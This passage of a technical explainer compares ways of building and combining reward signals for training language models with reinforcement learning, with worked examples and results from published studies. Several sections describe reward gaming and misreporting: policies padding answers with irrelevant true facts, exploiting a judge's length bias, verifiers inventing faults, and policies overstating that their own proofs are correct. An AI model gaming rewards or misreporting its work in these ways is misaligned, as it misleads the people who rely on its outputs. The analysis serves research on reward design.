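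The ordinary judge came fairly close to the specialised scorer, although it was clearly worse at ranking. In groups with one correct answer among eight, it ranked that answer first 52.3% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the specialised scorer and 12.5% by chance. It still came close partly because 57% of all groups contained only right or only wrong answers. Those groups have no correct order, so a better ranker has no advantage in them.

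On hard problems, groups often contain only wrong answers, and an exact checker's rewards also have the low variance that Razin and colleagues warn about. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the variance of a 0-or-1 reward is about 0.01, and 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. A graded scorer could be useful on such problems if it gives higher scores to the failed attempts that came closest. The study tested this with 50 steps of training on the 1,758 problems that the policy had solved at most three times in eight. Training with the reference-free scorer raised accuracy on MATH500 by 1.9 points to 74.1%, and training with the answer key raised it to 75.3%. The gap of 1.2 points is not statistically significant, but accuracy on the training problems near the end was also lower with the scorer (19.6%) than with the answer key (23.0%). The scorer made the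 policy more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve, but the share of test problems with at least one success in four attempts stayed at 85%.

The study attributes the weaker result to overconfidence. On these problems the scorer's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller margin than the answer key's 1 and 0. But the reward in this experiment also added partial credit to the probability, based on the share of the solution that came before the first error, up to half of the remaining distance to 1. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.2 and an error halfway through would receive 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.4. The partial credit, which was meant to help, may therefore explain much of the narrow margin, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of overconfidence.

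Both authors work at FuturixAI, the company that built the scorer, and nobody else has repeated the comparison. The study trained one small policy once with each reward, in one subject. It did not test a conventional preference model or a judge that writes out its reasoning as a reward, so it doesn't show how either would have done under the same conditions.

The scorer is also about fifteen times as large as the policy. It had no access to the answers, but a model of that size can solve many of these problems itself, so some of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one. The scorer was less reliable on computer programs. Before any adjustment, the answers it gave a probability above 0.9 were right 94% of the time in general knowledge and 87% in mathematics, but only 74% in programming, because a model that reads a program without running it can miss the rare input on which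 the program fails.

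## Ways of combining the accuracy score with a second reward

Developers usually want other qualities in an answer besides correctness, such as brevity, a set format or cited sources, and they can use a second reward for any of these. GRPO uses one advantage per answer, so the developer needs a rule for combining the two scores into one number. That rule determines how much accuracy the policy can give up for brevity and how much harm an error in the accuracy score does.

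Four answers to one question are enough to compare the rules. The accuracy and brevity scores both run from 0 to 1, and shorter answers get higher brevity scores.

| Answer | In fact | Accuracy score | Brevity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | correct | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | wrong | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The scorer has done well here, since both correct answers score higher than both wrong ones.

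### Weighted sums

The simplest rule adds the accuracy score $a$ to the brevity score $b$, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$r = a + w\,b$$

With equal weights ($w = 1$), the rewards of A, B, C and D are 1.1, 1.7, 1.5 and 0.8, so the wrong answer C gets a higher reward than the correct answer A. The group's mean reward is 1.275, which gives A an advantage of −0.175 and C an advantage of +0.225. The update therefore makes A less likely and C more likely.

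A brevity weight of 0.2 puts the correct answers back above the wrong ones, with rewards of 0.94, 0.98, 0.70 and 0.32. A leads C by 0.4 in accuracy and trails it by 0.8 in brevity, so any weight below 0.5 keeps A ahead. The weight must be smaller than the smallest gap in accuracy score between a correct and a wrong answer to rule out such reversals for answers of any length. That gap is 0.3 here, between B and C. It will differ on other questions, and developers can't measure it without knowing which answers are correct.

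A weighted sum assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same number of points of brevity at every level of both scores. Adding a constant to either score makes no difference in GRPO, but multiplying one of them by a constant changes its weight relative to the other. If a preference model's scores run from −10 to 10, a brevity score between 0 and 1 will have little effect on the sum. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, warns that rewards with high variance can dominate the sum even when the others have substantial weights.

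Weighted sums are still in use with learned scorers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an agent that searches documents and writes long reports, with the reward

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{cite}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

A judge model rates the report from 0 to 4 on each criterion of a rubric. $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the weighted average of these ratings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other terms reward the expected layout, good citations and sufficient use of the search tool. Together they make up half of the total reward, so a report that meets none of its content criteria can still get 0.5. A report with a rubric score of 0.4 and full marks on the other terms gets 0.7, which is more than the 0.4 given to a report with a rubric score of 0.8 and zero on the other terms.

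### Products

Multiplying the scores, $r = a\,b$, gives 0.18, 0.72, 0.50 and 0.12. C is again above A, because A's low brevity score removes four fifths of its reward. A product favours answers that do reasonably well on both scores, and these are not always the correct ones. An exponent can weaken the second factor, as in $a\,b^{w}$, and A overtakes C once $w$ falls below about 0.37.

A product depends on the scales of the scores in the opposite way to a sum. Multiplying all the values of one score by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, but adding a constant to them can. If every brevity score were higher by 1, the products would be 1.08, 1.52, 1.00 and 0.32, and A would be ahead of C. A product therefore suits probabilities and percentages, which have a real zero, but not the raw output of a preference model, whose zero is arbitrary. Raw preference scores can also be negative,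 so two bad scores can multiply into a good reward.

### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, removed the difference in scale before adding. Their method applies GRPO's normalisation to each reward separately and only then forms the weighted sum:

$$A_i = w_a\,\frac{a_i - \text{mean}(a)}{\text{std}(a)} + w_b\,\frac{b_i - \text{mean}(b)}{\text{std}(b)}$$

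A further normalisation over the whole batch stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

The argument for normalising each reward separately starts from a case with two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. Suppose one answer earns neither reward. The other has a total of 1 if it earns one reward and 2 if it earns both. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before dividing by the standard deviation, so the better answer gets +0.71 either way. Separate normalisation gives it +0.71 if it earns one reward and +1.41 if it earns both.

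For the four answers, equal weights give advantages of −0.43, +1.45, +0.68 and −1.70 before the batch step. Brevity varied slightly more than accuracy within the group, so the method ranks the answers as a plain sum would with a brevity weight of 0.88. C is still well ahead of A. Separate normalisation makes the chosen weights reflect how much each reward counts, but it doesn't put accuracy first. Like GRPO's own division, it also magnifies small differences. If four answers differ in length by only a few words, those differences count as much as the difference between right and wrong.

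In experiments on calling software tools, the method did somewhat better than adding the rewards first. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with it averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A version of GRPO without the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format. Both GRPO versions added the same rewards, so unequal scales can't fully explain why one of them failed to learn it.

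### Gates

A gate makes the second reward conditional on accuracy. One version pays 1 plus the brevity score if accuracy reaches a threshold $t$, and nothing otherwise:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + b & \text{if } a \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $t = 0.6$, the rewards are 1.2, 1.9, 0 and 0. Brevity now affects only how A and B compare. The two scores no longer need a common scale, since the accuracy score only determines whether an answer passes the threshold. But the threshold has to mean the same thing on every question. A calibrated probability of being right meets this condition, but a preference score, which ranks answers to the same question, may not.

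A gate also helps when every answer in a group is wrong. An exact checker gives all of these answers zero, so if the brevity reward is simply added, only length distinguishes them, and the policy learns to write the shortest wrong answer. With a gate, all the rewards are zero and the question has no effect on training.

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on competition mathematics. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers, as judged by an exact checker, and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit was much easier to learn than answering correctly. In training runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of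 0.25 had a clear effect. The researchers then gave the length reward only for correct answers.

| Length reward | Method | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For every short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For every short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For correct short answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

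The gate raised accuracy with both methods but also led to more overlong answers. Only the model trained with both the gate and separate normalisation was more accurate on AIME than before training. On the easier MATH benchmark, all four trained models were within a point of one another. With the gate, changing the length weight also had more predictable effects.

### Choosing one scorer at a time

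Some developers select one of two scorers for each answer. Meta did so for *Llama 2* (2023), which had a safety scorer $R_s$ and a helpfulness scorer $R_h$:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. On prompts without a safety tag, an unsafe response above the threshold received its helpfulness score, with no deduction for being unsafe. Meta then converted the scores from the 0-to-1 range back to an unbounded scale and standardised them, which made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

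A piecewise choice assumes that the two scorers' numbers are comparable, because an answer rated by one may be compared with an answer rated by the other. Suppose that answers with accuracy below 0.6 receive their accuracy score and the rest receive their brevity score. The four rewards are then 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and C beats A because C's accuracy score of 0.5 is higher than A's brevity score of 0.2. *Llama 2* had less of this problem, since a response that failed the safety threshold on an untagged prompt could score at most 0.15.

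Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, instead choose the source of the reward separately for each question. Their models answer questions about images. A rule scores the whole group of answers if the question has a checkable answer, and a learned scorer does otherwise, so no group mixes the two scales. They then add a format reward and a penalty for wrong answers shorter than the shortest correct answer in the group. They introduced the penalty because their policy had drifted towards brief, often incomplete answers. In the example, the penalty would apply to C, which is shorter than B, but not to D.

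### Constraints with a multiplier

A developer who puts a fixed weight on brevity doesn't know in advance how much accuracy the policy will lose for it. The developer can instead set a level that one of the measures must reach, and the weight is then adjusted during training to meet it. *LACONIC* (2026) maximises the reward while keeping the average length within a budget. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) minimises length while keeping accuracy close to that of a reference model. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) lowers the length budget during training as long as performance stays above a threshold.

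If the requirement is an average accuracy score of at least $\tau$, each answer's reward and the update after each batch are

$$r = b + \lambda a, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta(\tau - \bar a)\big)$$

where $\bar a$ is the batch's average accuracy score and $\eta$ a step size. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while accuracy is too low and falls when accuracy exceeds the target. *HIPO* (2026) uses this scheme to make a model comply with a developer's standing instructions while serving its users, except that $\lambda$ multiplies an advantage instead of a raw reward.

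Suppose the four answers are the whole batch, the target is 0.7, the step size is 5 and $\lambda$ starts at 1. The average accuracy score is 0.6, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.5 after each update while the average stays at that level. A beats C only when $\lambda$ is above 2, so the first two updates favour C, the third treats them equally and the fourth favours A. With a fixed $\lambda$, the rule is an ordinary weighted sum, as *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for a length constraint.

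*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found that if GRPO training adds the terms before normalising, changing one multiplier also alters the relative contribution of the other terms, because they all share one standard deviation. To address this, the paper normalises each term separately before weighting, as GDPO does.

The constraint also applies only to the average score across questions, so a policy could meet a target of 0.7 by giving excellent answers to easy questions and curt, wrong ones to hard questions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that multiplier methods guarantee their limits only for an average over the policies produced during training, which is of little use to a developer who must release one model. The paper instead uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the expected cost is above its limit.

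### Strict priority

Under strict priority, brevity counts only between answers with the same accuracy score. Graded scores seldom tie, so brevity rarely matters. The four answers all have different accuracy scores, so they rank A, B, C, D. A comes before B because its accuracy score is 0.1 higher, even though B is much briefer. The rule becomes useful when accuracy takes only a few values, such as the 0 or 1 given by an exact checker.

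Alibaba's *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) combined an exact checker with a learned scorer in this way. With $r_v$ as the checker's verdict and $r_m$ as the learned score, the reward is

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

The first term is a logistic function of the learned score and lies between 0 and 1. The second subtracts 1 from the reward of every answer that the checker rejects, so accepted answers always get positive rewards and rejected answers get negative ones. For example, an accepted answer with a learned score of −2 gets 0.27, while a rejected answer with a learned score of +2 gets −0.27. Among accepted answers, and among rejected ones, a higher learned score gives a higher reward.

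The formula always gives right answers a higher reward than wrong ones, but the gap can be very small. If the learned score were −10 for the right answer and +10 for the wrong one, their rewards would be 0.007 and −0.007, and they would get almost the same advantage. This should be uncommon, because Alibaba trained the scorer on about 618,000 problems to rank solutions with correct final answers above the others. Alibaba also restricted reinforcement learning to questions that earlier models had answered correctly in two to five of eight attempts, so most groups were likely to contain both right and wrong answers.

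### HERO

The hybrid method that Tao and colleagues propose, called HERO, keeps right and wrong answers further apart. For each problem it proceeds as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers, and an exact checker marks each one 0 or 1.
2. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM scores the same answers.
3. HERO separates the accepted answers from the rejected ones and rescales the scores within each part. The lowest score in a part goes to the bottom of a narrow range and the highest to the top.
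4. It multiplies the rewards by a weight for the problem, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more.

With $s_i$ as the reward model's score and $v_i$ as the checker's verdict, step 3 is

$$\hat r_i = v_i - \alpha + 2\alpha\,\frac{s_i - \min s}{\max s - \min s}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from answers with the same verdict. The general formula allows a different width for each part, but the experiments used the same value for both: 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and 0.1 for the rest. If a checker accepts A and B, and the accuracy scores take the place of the reward model's, the four rewards at $\alpha = 0.05$ are 1.05, 0.95, 0.05 and −0.05. A rejected answer always stays at least 0.9 below an accepted one.

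When the checker gives every answer the same verdict, the learned scores still distinguish the answers, so the policy can learn from them. However, the rescaling spreads the scores across the full range even when they differ only by noise, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then removes the limit that the narrow range was meant to set. The division would also cancel the weight from step 4, because that weight multiplies every reward in the group equally. The weight has an effect only if training omits the division or applies the weight afterwards.

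When trained on easy-to-verify problems, HERO scored 66.3% on hard-to-verify tasks, compared with 54.6% for the reward model alone and 57.1% for the checker alone. It also beat both on easy-to-verify tests, scoring 62.0%. When the training problems were hard to verify, its advantage was much smaller (56.5%, two to three points above either signal alone). This is consistent with HERO's design, because a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejects can rise only to the top of the rejected range, far below any accepted answer. With a weaker starting model, HERO also had the best average on the hard-to-verify tasks, but on one of the two test sets it scored 28.4%, compared with 31.6% for the checker alone.

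Tao and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the checker's verdict and the reward model's score, which they call naive blending. They gave the checker 10%, 50% or 90% of the weight. The blends scored between 60.2% and 61.4% on hard-to-verify problems, compared with 73.2% for HERO. HERO's figure matches its result on only one of the two hard-to-verify test sets. On that set, the checker alone had scored 61.0% and the reward model alone 57.2%, so blending did about as well as the checker alone. It may have failed to improve on the checker partly because the two rewards have different scales. The reward model's scores for correct answers spread over at least six points, while the checker's verdicts differ by one.

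Most of HERO's gain seems to come from splitting the answers before using the learned scores. Without the weighting by problem, HERO still reached 69.4% on the hard-to-verify problems. A reward model ten times as large made no consistent difference. Accuracy rose from 62.0% to 62.8% on the easy-to-verify tests but fell from 73.2% to 71.4% on the hard-to-verify ones. Grading the rejected answers mattered more than grading the accepted ones.

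### Priority through separate teachers

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, October 2026) applies strict priority without computing a combined reward. The method first trains specialist models on different rewards, such as reasoning quality and conciseness. A student model then writes answers, and the method checks each one against the objectives in order of priority. The first objective that an answer fails determines which specialist acts as teacher, and the student learns to match that teacher's token probabilities on the answer. An answer fails a yes-or-no objective if it gets less than full marks, and a graded objective if it scores below the group's average. An answer that passes every objective has no teacher and leaves the student essentially unchanged.

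In the example, C and D go to the accuracy teacher because their accuracy scores are below the average of 0.6. A passes on accuracy but has below-average brevity, so it goes to the conciseness teacher. B passes both tests. A further step removes the parts of a teacher's correction that conflict with those of higher-priority teachers.

Jang and colleagues compared ways of combining rewards on three sets of competition problems, using a 30-billion-parameter model. They checked correctness against exact answers and used a judge model to score the quality of the reasoning. One of the methods was a gate that rewards reasoning quality and conciseness only when the answer is correct.

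| Training | Accuracy | Conciseness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 0.785 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 55.9% | 0.886 |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | 70.0% | 0.810 |
| Correctness gate | 73.4% | 0.799 |
| Priority with two teachers | 74.5% | 0.798 |

With equal weights, the average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and accuracy fell by 15 points. Even a weight of 25 to 1 didn't quite restore accuracy to its original level, whereas the simple gate raised it above that level. The teacher method's lead over the gate is small. Two further training runs of the teacher method gave 74.1% and 75.1%, and the gate was run only once. The reasoning specialist had already reached 74.4% on its own, so the student mainly preserved its teacher's accuracy while becoming slightly more concise.

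Strict priority can also leave the objectives at the end of the list with too little influence on training, because an answer reaches them only after passing all the others. With four teachers, accuracy rose to 74.8%, but the scores for checking one's work and for efficient reasoning ended slightly below those of the untrained model.

### When the accuracy score is wrong

The gates and priority rules in these experiments used known answers to determine what was correct. Without an answer key, they have to use the learned accuracy score instead. The scorer could make a mistake, such as giving C 0.7 instead of 0.5.

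| Rule | C at 0.5 | C at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1.5, second | 1.7, tied for first |
| Sum with brevity weight 0.2 | 0.70, third | 0.90, third |
| Product | 0.50, second | 0.70, second |
| Separate normalisation, equal weights | 0.68, second | 1.23, second |
| Piecewise choice at 0.6 | 0.5, second | 1.0, first |
| Gate at 0.6 | 0, tied for last | 2.0, first |
| Strict priority on the raw score | third | third |
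| HERO with an exact checker | 0.05, third | 0.05, third |

The gate protected accuracy best while the scores were right, but it now rewards the wrong answer more than any other. Scoring errors that don't cross the threshold have no effect, but an error that does cross it adds the full brevity bonus. The small brevity weight limits the damage because C's reward rises only by the size of the scoring error, though C's advantage still changes from −0.035 to +0.115.

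Underrating correct answers does less harm to a gate than overrating wrong ones. If the scorer gives the correct answer A only 0.55, the gate gives no reward to A, C or D, and the policy moves towards B. With the small brevity weight instead, A's reward falls to 0.59, below C's 0.70. A gate therefore suits a scorer that rarely accepts wrong answers, even if it rejects many correct ones. The reward model in the HERO study, however, accepted many wrong answers on hard problems at every threshold tested.

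Inflating every accuracy score by the same amount doesn't change the advantages from a weighted sum, but it does affect rules that compare scores with a fixed level. If the scorer overrates every answer by 0.1, C reaches the gate's threshold of 0.6. In the constraint example, the average rises from 0.6 to the target of 0.7, so the multiplier stops rising and the policy continues to favor C over A. Before using either rule with a learned scorer, a developer needs to check its scores against some answers of known correctness.

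The same mistake does less harm under the teacher method. With a score of 0.7, C passes on accuracy and is briefer than average, so it goes uncorrected, but the student doesn't learn to produce it more often either. This benefit depends on having good teachers. If the unreliable scorer also supplied the reward for training the accuracy specialist, its mistakes could reach the student through that specialist.

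HERO and the Qwen2.5-Math formula keep C, the wrong answer, below the correct answers even if the learned scorer overrates it, because an exact checker has already rejected it. This protection is lost if another learned scorer replaces the exact checker. In HERO, a wrong answer that the replacement accepted would get at least 0.95, and a correct answer that it rejected would get at most 0.05.

Another option is to stop rewarding higher accuracy scores beyond a certain point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and adapts a method for this that Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023. The method uses multipliers to hold a reward model's score at a target instead of maximising it. The multipliers can become negative, so training can push the score back down when it overshoots. To find the target, the developer first trains policies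 to maximise the reward model's score and records the score at which a more trustworthy measure of quality stops improving. For correctness, this requires known answers for at least a sample of the questions.

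## What a second reward adds and what it can undo

Developers may add a second reward to cover a quality that the accuracy score does not measure, such as relevance, or to train the policy to judge its own answers, so that it presents a doubtful answer as doubtful. The second reward may also introduce an aim that conflicts with accuracy, such as pleasing the user. Whether accuracy improves or declines depends on what the second reward measures and on how the two rewards are combined.

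### Facts that answer the question

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem of true but irrelevant statements in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was trained at Meta on about 4,000 questions calling for long factual answers. The researchers based the accuracy score on VeriScore, an automatic fact-checking method. A language model splits the answer into claims, a program searches Google for evidence on each one, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. Meta's version runs these steps in parallel, which cuts the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, fast enough for use during training.

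If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $F$ of them, the full reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

The first term is the share of claims that are true, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail through a natural logarithm, so each further true claim adds less than the one before. The third term adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the policy's answer better than one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

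Suppose one answer makes five claims, all true, and another makes 50 claims, of which 40 are true. The first term gives them 0.833 and 0.784, so the short answer scores higher with an eighth as many true claims. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the detail term reverses the order, and the total rewards are 1.012 and 1.156. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the short answer stays ahead, at 0.851 against 0.821. The two rewards are equal when $\lambda$ is about 0.026.

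However, the detail term counts true claims on any subject. In an early experiment, the policy answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by describing Wildes as an immigration attorney, mentioning that few details were available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The third term is meant to discourage such answers. With $\mu = 0.1$, an answer that beats the reference and has 40 true claims out of 50 gets 0.884, while one that loses to the reference and has 45 out of 50 gets 0.882. Relevance is worth about five true claims in 50 here, so a digression with enough facts can still get the higher reward. The term also has no effect on a question if all the sampled answers beat the reference, or if none does, because it then cancels out of the advantages.

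Chen and colleagues trained the model using different parts of the reward. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
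| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the answers became far more factual, but GPT-4o picked them less often than the untrained model's. The researchers had expected this reward to make answers shorter and less detailed. In this run, the answers instead contained more supported claims but became less relevant. Adding a small reward for detail improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The resulting model was the best in the table on factual measures alone, but it had added general statements that were correct and had little to do with the question.

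The relevance reward raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. Weighting detail heavily lowered the win rate again, to 45.7%. The researchers rewarded precision and relevance, but not detail, in their main model. Its answers still contained 23% more supported claims than the untrained model's.

Relevance alone would have been a poor substitute for the accuracy score. The same study compared QwQ-32B, a model trained for long reasoning, with its ordinary counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time, although the evidence supported only 38.3% of the claims in them, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5.

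Training and the final evaluation used different models both for checking claims and for comparing answers, so the policy's gains don't depend on the quirks of one network. But both versions of VeriScore split answers into claims and search Google for evidence, so the evaluation would miss a mistake common to both. Nobody checked the answers by hand, which would cost $4 per answer according to an estimate cited by Chen and colleagues.

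### A length reward that restrains the judge

A second reward can also compensate for a known weakness in the accuracy score. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions for tasks such as cooking a dish or selling a share of an apartment. An 8-billion-parameter judge compares the instructions with a procedure from the web and gives them 1 if it finds no critical failure and 0 if it finds any. For example, one model's instructions for selling the share left out the 30 days in which the co-owners may exercise their right to buy. On 200 examples, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 80.5% of the time.

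The researchers added a reward for correctly numbered steps and another for length. If $\rho$ is the length of the answer divided by the length of the web procedure, the length reward is

$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\rho - 1| \le 0.2 \\ \exp\left(-5\,\dfrac{|\rho-1|-0.2}{0.8}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer gets the full length reward if it is no more than 20% longer or shorter than the web procedure. The reward falls to 0.42 for an answer 34% longer and to 0.13 for one 53% longer. The table shows the results of preliminary runs without this reward.

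| Model | Before training | With length reward | Without length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answers the judge passed | 30.3% | 43.5% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, average tokens | – | 98 | 130 |
| Qwen3-8B, answers the judge passed | 38.5% | 48.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, average tokens | – | 97 | 149 |

Dropping the length reward raised both the judge's score and the length of the answers, and the extra length may explain the whole rise in the score. A developer who looked only at the score would miss this and conclude that the length reward did harm. In another analysis in the study, which covered answers from seven models, each extra percentage point of relative length went with odds of passing about 1.5% higher, after allowing for topic, number of steps and materials. At that rate, answers from the two runs with the length reward would pass about 56% and 68% of the time if they were as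 long as those in the preliminary runs. The answers in the preliminary runs actually passed 54% and 67% of the time.

Longer answers may pass more often because the judge is biased towards length or because they are better. Chang and colleagues favour the first explanation and call the effect length gaming. In early experiments, they found that rewording a procedure at greater length could raise its score even when the rewording was meant to add no information. However, missing times, quantities and temperatures were among the most common failures, and longer steps have more room for these details. Some of the lost score may therefore have reflected real improvements in the answers.

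Most of the gain that remained with the length reward also appeared when other models judged the answers. The smaller model's pass rate rose by 13.2 points when scored by the judge used in training, and by about 9 points when scored by either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Proofs that come with a self-assessment

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning when it trained R1. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) went back to a learned scorer in *DeepSeekMath-V2* because many proof problems have no final answer to compare with a key, and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer.

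The scorer, called a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians first scored a sample of machine-written proofs. The verifier was then trained on these by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematician's.

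Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the correct low score while citing faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a meta-verifier on these grades to check whether the faults in an analysis are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade and continued the training. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The resulting model can both score proofs and check analyses of them.

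The policy had a related weakness. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They gave it a second reward for assessing itself accurately:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the grade for the written self-assessment. A response in the wrong format gets no reward. The table assumes the self-assessment gets full marks for its reasoning wherever the policy's score is accurate.

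| Verifier's view of the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1.00 |
| Right | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.00 |

A policy that admits its proof is wrong gets a reward of 0.24, and one that claims the same proof is right gets 0. If the policy finds and fixes the error before finishing, it can get 1, so the best strategy is to look for errors and fix them. The policy's prompt includes these grading rules and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

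The weights also give the proof strict priority over the self-assessment. A correct proof gets at least 0.76, however badly the policy assesses it. A proof with minor errors gets between 0.38 and 0.62, and a wrong proof always gets less than 0.38. Any self-assessment weight below one third would preserve this priority, provided the two weights add up to 1.

This reward doesn't encourage the policy to report how sure it is. Suppose the policy has a 70% chance of being right and a 30% chance of having made a fatal error. Leaving aside the reward for the written analysis, a self-score of 1 earns 0.7 on average, a self-score of 0.5 earns 0.5, and a self-score of 0 earns 0.3. The policy therefore does best by calling the proof rigorous, even though 30% of such claims will be false.

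"Right" in all these cases means right according to the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error, a policy that detects it and gives itself 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that gives itself 1 can get the full reward. The self-assessment reward therefore discourages honesty when the policy detects an error that the verifier misses.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A plain 0-or-1 reward for correctness encourages guessing, because a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. It also gives a lucky guess as much credit as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the policy follow each answer with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

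$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

To see what this reward encourages, let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right. The expected reward is

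$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of the average reward with respect to the stated confidence $q$ is $2(p-q)$, which is positive when $q$ is below $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, and negative when $q$ is above it. The policy therefore maximizes its average reward by stating $q = p$. At that point the average penalty is $p(1-p)$ and the average reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the same reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

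The second result depends on the correctness term. Without it, a policy that honestly states its chance $p$ of being right receives $-p(1-p)$ on average, which is −0.21 when $p$ is 70% and −0.25 when it is 50%. The policy can get the maximum of 0 with an answer that is certain to be right, but also with one that is certain to be wrong if it states zero confidence, and on a hard question the second kind is much easier to produce.

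Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with this and other rewards in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions about supplied texts with some of the texts missing, and on the easiest part of the mathematics set DeepMath.

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
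|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
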